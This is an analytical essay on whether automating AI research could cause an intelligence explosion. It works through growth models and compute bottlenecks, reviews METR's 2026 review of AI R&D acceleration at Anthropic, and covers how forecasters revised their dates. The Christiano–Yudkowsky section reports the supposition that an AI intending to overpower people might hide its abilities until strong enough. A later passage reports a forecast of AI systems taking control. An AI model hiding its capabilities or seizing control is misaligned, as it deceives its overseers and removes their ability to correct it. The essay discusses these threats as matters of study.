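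The λ in this calculation is the one Naam criticised for implying that extra researchers help one another. Suppose instead that r stays at about 1.4 but researchers do get in each other's way. The date moves a long way:

| λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.4, as fitted | 17 months |
| 1 | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 44 months |

The same r gives a gradual change with the penalties that economists usually assume for people. Even the fitted case would take 29 months with the slower start that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tripling each year.

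All these times assume that progress on the first day of full automation is no faster than today's, but it could be much faster. In a separate calculation, Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI's chips could run. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and an AI agent used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That works out to 20 million researchers, though the true number could be roughly ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

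If full automation multiplied the research workforce only a thousandfold, progress would immediately become 32 times faster with λ = 0.5, and the 44 months would shrink to about six weeks. The size of the initial workforce could therefore matter more than the exact value of r. But a speedup that large would also require enough chips to test all the new ideas.

### Acceleration without infinity

In the power-law equation, any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is partly a result of the equation's form. (His r is the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β, though both cross 1 at the same point.) He considers a population of AI researchers in which each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Growth is then

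dA/dt = k × A × log A

which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

The minimum time per round described earlier also keeps growth finite. Suppose that ability starts at 1 and rises by its own square. Continuous improvement would make it infinite after one unit of time, but in rounds of one unit each it goes

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

With three-month rounds, that is still a 1,806-fold rise in a year.

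Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress is first exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI takes over and shortens each round of improvement, then becomes a much faster exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Finally, it flattens as the software approaches some limit. On this view, an r above 1 describes only the phase in which the rounds are getting shorter, and extending the curve beyond that phase would overestimate progress.

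He also warns that whether progress accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A measure can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its score only rises to 100%.

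Most models of r measure efficiency, meaning the number of researchers each chip can run, because it has a natural scale and intelligence does not. Ord points out that such a model strictly describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of minds grows but their quality stays the same. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because the researchers could also choose to make better minds.

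Acceleration could also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system with two necessary steps, each using half of the total computation. If AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one step, the system becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that ends this way a "growth spurt".

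They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when it makes a model run faster, and to help less with designing new kinds of model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noah Smith summarises on his blog Noahpinion, is more optimistic. Patel thinks AI research is much like mathematics because a system can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and he expects such practice to bring AI to the level of the best human researchers. The disagreement is partly about which discoveries matter. Researchers can test whether a program runs faster in minutes, but they may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new kind of model is better.

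### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers need chips to run experiments that test their ideas, as well as to think. A project with a fixed stock of chips cannot get more compute for experiments just by improving the software its researchers run on. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily thought can replace experiments in research. If σ is above 1, researchers can make this substitution well enough for progress to keep growing, perhaps by choosing their tests more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps useful research effort, however many researchers there are.

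Tom Davidson of Forethought sets out the size of that ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. In his example, which corresponds to σ = 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If thought and experiments start with equal weight, the standard formula gives

greatest speed-up = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

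| σ | Greatest speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

A 30-fold ceiling on the speedup of software progress rules out a runaway, but it would still allow thirty years of progress in one year, which is sudden by ordinary standards. With a twofold ceiling, even unlimited researchers would only halve the time needed. Suddenness therefore depends more on how far σ is below 1 than on whether it is above or below 1.

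Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how four companies' purchases responded to prices. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, for a total of 27 company-years. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by buying much more of it per employee, computing and labor are good substitutes.

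Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which means an explosion could continue without more chips. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

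The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. The price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more calculations per employee, so they appear to have replaced labour with computing. But the price of a test at the scale of the newest model rose faster than wages, and the companies did not cut back on such tests, so the tests appear indispensable.

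The second estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much computing each company used for research. Whitfill and Wu had no record of this, so they assumed it was always one third of what the company used for training. As they acknowledge, this assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the model's very close fit to the data is little evidence for the model.

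The fraction itself is doubtful. Whitfill and Wu took it from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, in which the ratio of experiments to training was one to three. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which the ratio was nine to one, with experiments and other unreleased work taking 90% of research computing and final training runs 10%. Some of this gap must come from different definitions, but a ratio that uncertain cannot support a firm conclusion.

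The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. Adding the size of the training runs to the regression reversed the result, but it should have made no difference if raw computing power were the right thing to count. Pricing computing power differently lowered the estimate to 0.89, just below 1.

The main question is whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they can, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments grows along with the amount of thinking. If every important test must be nearly as large as the newest model, better software reduces the computing needed for the test and the model in the same proportion. The company can then train a larger model, but it can't run more tests for each one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that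 AI might learn to do this better.

An experiment inside a company could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be cheaper with AI agents as the labour. Companies could spend even less by asking managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but the managers have seen projects delayed by shortages of staff and chips.

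The supply of chips may not stay fixed for long either. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the research loop. In its simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This supports an explosion, but possibly a gradual one, because factories and power stations take years to build.

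### How strong the loop is now

In a 2026 essay on Smith's blog, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He drew on OpenAI's records, in which its models, working without help, reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. He expects AI to become able to improve itself without people, but doubts that this improvement will keep accelerating on its own without a major conceptual breakthrough.

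Cunningham and colleagues also find the loop too weak, but by much less. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which requires 15% more research effort if the return to research is 1. If a one-point improvement in AI makes research at least 15% more productive, the next point comes at least as quickly as the last without extra people or chips. They estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9%, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report.

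This makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be. They think it is getting stronger, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is warranted because if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required gain drops from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough.

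The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Smith's account on Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas does not by itself rule out an explosion. The estimates that put r at 1.4 also assume that ideas get harder to find (β is about 1), but growth still accelerates because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The scale used to measure progress may partly explain why progress takes more and more resources. Each point on the Epoch index takes roughly the same percentage increase in computing power, so later points require larger absolute increases even if AI research is as productive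 as ever.

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, think an explosion is possible on the existing evidence. They agree that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger one, but think newer systems are probably close to the threshold. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent. Several other judgements also come from the same small group. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, the study of experiment compute and the Cunningham paper, and Davidson co-wrote the Chan paper and the simulation.

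Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the figures describe the same stage of automation. The strength of the loop is

returns to research × pass-through

where pass-through is the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. A loop of strength 1 just sustains itself.

| Judgement | Situation | Returns × pass-through | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | AI as it is now | Not separated here | 0.1 to 0.2 |
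| Cunningham and colleagues | AI as it is now | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chan and colleagues | After full automation | 1.4 × 1 | 1.4 |

Cunningham's figure and Chan's differ most in the pass-through. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues describe a period when people still do much of the work, so each improvement adds less to research. Both could be right, in which case the loop would cross the threshold on the way to full automation. But Chan's figure of 1.4 doesn't account for any shortage of experiments. If thought and experiments each make up a fixed half of research effort, the pass-through is only 0.5 even after full automation, which reduces the loop's strength from 1.4 to 0.7.

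Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to track how close the threshold is. The gain in research from each point of AI ability should equal the share of research spending used to run AI, multiplied by a number they put between 0.15 and 0.3. If that number is 0.3, the loop sustains itself once running AI takes about half of all research spending, but if it is 0.15, the loop would fall just short even if running AI took all of it. With Chan's higher return of 1.4, the required share would be between 37% and 73%.

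Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. It must therefore have started at 1% or less, but the announcement doesn't show whether it rose to 1% or to nearly 100%.

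## Whether the speed-up begins before human level

Trained systems already write code and help with experiments, though they still fail at work that any good researcher can do. The plain case instead assumes that machines do no research until brain-level AI starts running. If current systems already speed up research, the pace will have risen before any system reaches brain level, and reaching it may bring no jump. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known advocate of this continuity argument.

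Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a long dispute between the two. Christiano argues that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier that was still useful, so transformative technologies should rarely appear without useful forerunners. In 2018 he made this view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

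World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. On Christiano's view, the world would go through several years of obviously rapid growth before anything like an explosion. Although he is known for this view, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's test concerns the economy, so its result can differ from that of the one-year line between sudden and gradual. Suppose AI well below human level doubles world output in four years, and the first brain-level AI then becomes far superhuman in six months. Christiano's prediction would be correct, but the step from brain-level AI would still be sudden because it took less than a year.

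### The last missing ability

Yudkowsky answers that progress can look smooth in hindsight, to someone who knows what to measure, without looking smooth at the time. In Alexander's illustration, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. When it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society, although the rate of improvement hasn't changed.

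He also gives two reasons why world output might not register the early stages. Governments can delay products such as self-driving cars for years, so useful AI may exist without adding much to the economy. And an AI that meant to overpower people might hide its ability. If its IQ were 200 and doubling every six months, and it needed 800 to succeed, it would have to hide its ability for only a year. The first reason counts against the test more than against continuity. An AI company needs nobody's approval to use its models in its own research, so research could speed up well before the economy does.

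Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that adding the last missing ability can bring large gains all at once. No slightly worse nuclear bomb came before the first one. For hundreds of millions of years, as animals evolved better brains, they gained only somewhat better memories or a few more instincts. Then the step from apes to humans brought language, mathematics and eventually spaceships.

The bomb is a less clear example than it seems, because fissions multiply before the chain reaction can sustain itself. The reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. While k is below 1, each fission started from outside leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team measured this rise as they built the first reactor in 1942, and they could tell in advance roughly when it would sustain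 itself, though Yudkowsky is right that the world outside noticed nothing. AI research may work similarly. A self-improvement loop that stayed at 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for present AI, would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as without the loop.

The example of human evolution has a different weakness. Evolution never selected animals for their ability to do science, so there was no reason for early versions of that ability to appear. AI companies constantly look for research ability and use every partial success, which makes a hidden final ability less likely. But companies find it hard to train abilities they can't easily test, such as judging which research is worth doing.

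### What the last tenth of the work is worth

Suppose that research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and that AI takes over the tasks that fill 90% of researchers' time. Even if it does them instantly, people must still do the other 10%. If all the staff move to that work, they finish a year's research in a tenth of a year, so the gain is at most tenfold. When AI takes over a share f of the work,

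greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The formula is the same as for waiting on experiments, except that AI may eventually take over the remaining tasks too. When AI does 99% of the tasks, the speed-up is limited to a hundredfold, and at 100% the limit disappears. Automating the last 10% of the tasks could therefore matter more than automating the first 90%.

How much more depends on how fast the AI works, since it does not really finish its share instantly.

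| Speed of AI on the tasks it does | Pace with 90% automated | Pace with 100% automated | Gain from the last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times human | 2.5 | 3 | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 100 | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 1,000 | 101 times |

If the AI works ten times as fast as people, finishing the automation less than doubles the pace, which supports Christiano. If it does the work of a thousand people, through speed or numbers, finishing the automation multiplies the pace a hundredfold, and the last ability has the effect Yudkowsky describes.

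The pace at which AI takes over tasks also matters. If the share of work left to people halves every year, the limit on the speed-up doubles every year, with no sudden change near the end. If AI takes over another tenth of the original work each year, the limit reaches tenfold after nine years and disappears in the tenth, when no work is left to people.

A tenfold limit may be too generous, because it assumes that ten times as many people can do the remaining work ten times as fast. With a parallel penalty of 0.5, they would do it only about three times as fast. The limit may also be too strict, because researchers can change how they work to rely more on what AI does easily, for instance by letting it try a hundred ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. Chan and colleagues conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But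 they say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

### Why an early start is not a slower one

The whole change need not take longer if AI starts speeding up research early, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that brain-level AI is ten years of ordinary progress away, that AI far beyond any human is another twenty, and that brain-level AI makes research 40 times as fast. In one scenario, weaker AI doesn't speed up research at all. In the other, it doubles the pace halfway to brain level and later raises it to five times the ordinary rate.

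| Progress to be made, in years at the ordinary pace | Without early help | With early help |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Next 3 | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Last 2 before brain level | 2 years | 5 months |
| 20 beyond brain level | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 10.5 years | 7.4 years |

If AI helps with research before it reaches brain level, the pace of progress rises eightfold at brain level instead of 40-fold. The visible acceleration gives people almost two years of warning. But the step beyond brain level still takes six months, so it is sudden, and everything happens three years sooner.

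Early help could lengthen that step if the weaker systems had already found the easy improvements and filled the spare chips. If brain-level AI then made research only 15 times as fast, the step would take 16 months. The total would be 8.2 years, still shorter than without early help.

### How much AI helps one person

Controlled experiments give the smallest estimates of how much AI has helped so far. In early 2025 METR let open-source programmers use AI on some of their tasks and not on others, and found that the tasks with AI took 19% longer. In a later round, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (METR 2026). The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. METR thinks the real gain could be much higher, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most tend to be missing from the experiment.

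People's own estimates are larger. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) said that AI tools made them a median of three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In retrospect, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around when the experiment found that AI tools slowed programmers down. The survey and the experiment covered different people, and value is different from speed, but the mismatch is a good reason to discount what people report.

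Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research its models lead, meaning that they complete the work with only high-level human supervision. The share was 1% or less early in 2026, and Chan and colleagues report that it had reached 26% by August. One weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Naam points out that on the company's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work but completes none of it with full autonomy.

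Fully automating 26% of the work would make research at most 1.35 times as fast, according to the formula for partial automation. Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and models do together, and the index doesn't measure how much time a person saves on that work.

OpenAI's records of real research tasks look much less impressive. Naam reports that OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, they would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. The longest tasks they could complete with an 80% success rate were those that take a person 15 minutes, and that limit was no higher in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. On METR's coding tests, a leading model managed three-hour tasks at the same success rate. AI 2027 had projected about 11 hours by July, 44 times the limit in OpenAI's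 records.

Naam takes this gap as a warning against trusting benchmarks, and he seems right. The gap is weaker evidence against acceleration, because researchers probably give better models harder tasks, which would keep the success rate flat while the models improved. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can also still save a person most of a day.

### METR's report from inside Anthropic

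Measuring the pace of progress is the most direct way to detect a speed-up, but a faster pace may have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI did very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which people invented. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

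Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too soon to tell whether AI progress had begun to accelerate in early 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump.

Anthropic's published estimates rose gradually over the year. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

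METR, an outside group, then reviewed the data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

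Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

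METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute was growing no faster than before. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part at the start, in late 2025. If the pace is twice the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the overall pace is instead 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same calculation gives about 1.2 or 2.1 times.

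Staff told METR that the models mostly help people and rarely contribute entirely on their own, though there are signs that this will change soon. A large speed-up is therefore compatible with OpenAI's 15-minute tasks. It also fits the continuity argument, since the pace seems to have risen while people were still doing research at every stage. METR (2026) had earlier objected, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

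METR's staff found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. They are not confident of this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company whose progress doubles must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR, but she did not take part in the Anthropic project or see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps.

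Progress comes from better software and from larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, software must supply the whole speed-up. If software normally accounts for half of progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If it accounts for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Software research needs experiments as well as intellectual labour. If the two matter equally and combine in the simplest way economists use, doubling or tripling output without more experiments takes four or nine times the labour, respectively.

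Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

The estimate agrees with what Anthropic's employees say. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what employees had reported a few months earlier with another model. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

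A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the other measurements. The partial-automation formula implies that AI would have to save at least 90% of researchers' time, but AI leads only about a quarter of the work, and programmers in METR's own experiment saved at most 18% of their time. That experiment used older models and outside programmers, and Anthropic can spend far more computing power on each task than those programmers could. Even so, a gap this wide suggests either that the models inside the company are very different from those outside it, or that Cotra's reasoning starts from too high a number. If AI makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, her first two steps require a labour gain of only about 1.7 to 2 times.

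### Objections to the doubling

The result depends a good deal on which models one counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices of analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration comes from those scores rather than from faster progress.

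METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI improves fastest, and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that another story fits almost as well. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than the Opus series before it. If moving to the larger family gave a one-off jump, the trend afterwards need be only 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the unreleased models on the graph share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying model, in which case they add little independent evidence. A slope 1.63 times as steep would still be a substantial acceleration,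 so this criticism shrinks the result without removing it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace afterwards, cannot explain the trend once the unreleased models are on the graph. A sceptic could still explain the public models that way. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

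The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the grounds for attributing the acceleration to AI, which were Cotra's main interest. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

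METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it did not fully accept the company's account. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

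Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, when AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing in November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. The estimate is close to two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the public evidence isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

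### How forecasters have moved

The report changed many forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" that can do every part of AI research. According to thezvi, the group's Eli Lifland moved his median date for it from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now think 2027 is likely unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known member, had seen only about a 4% chance of acceleration as fast as METR estimated.

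Christiano has changed his view too. According to thezvi's summary of his November talks and interview, Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months. He has also called for a pause.

This does not contradict Christiano's continuity argument, which was about the shape of progress and not its date. But it makes his test, in which a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling, harder to meet. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and world output has been growing far more slowly. If output began doubling every year before the end of the decade, there would barely be time for a four-year doubling first. Christiano could then be right that AI research sped up gradually, and Yudkowsky right that the change would seem sudden to everyone else.

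The new forecasts are not independent of one another. Lifland's group named METR's report as its largest single influence, and Lifland and Kokotajlo commented on a draft of Cotra's essay. Mowshowitz thinks METR's report should have surprised people less, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend for months. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that the date depends heavily on small differences in how quickly progress accelerates.

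It is easy to see why. Suppose again that AI far beyond any human is 20 years of ordinary progress away.

| Pace now | If the pace stays constant | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 15 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 times | 10 years | 3 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 times | 6.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

Whether progress keeps accelerating matters much more than whether today's speed-up is 1.3x or 3x. METR's report is mainly evidence about the current pace. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, and one year of faster progress is very little evidence to judge that from.

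In September, before METR's report came out, Naam published his estimate that the loop is far too weak. The report does little to weaken two of his reasons. The models still need skilled people to set their direction, and acceleration with human help does not show that the process would keep speeding up without that help. His view that measured progress had not accelerated now looks weaker, at least for Anthropic.

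Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected a gradual path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of a project and finally runs whole research cycles. The researchers disagreed about what would follow, and academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

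The sample probably overstates how widely researchers hold these views. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and Field and colleagues found ten of them through personal networks and recommendations. The academics' doubts may partly reflect how little they can see of the companies' work, while people at the companies have money and reputations invested in rapid progress.

The interviewees predicted secrecy more accurately. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. One reason they gave was that computing power is worth more in research than in serving customers. One participant suggested that $100,000 of it might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that expectation, and the clearest signs of acceleration came from them. Christiano's argument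 was that useful but imperfect AI would serve as a warning to the public, but most people will get that warning late if companies keep their best systems to themselves.
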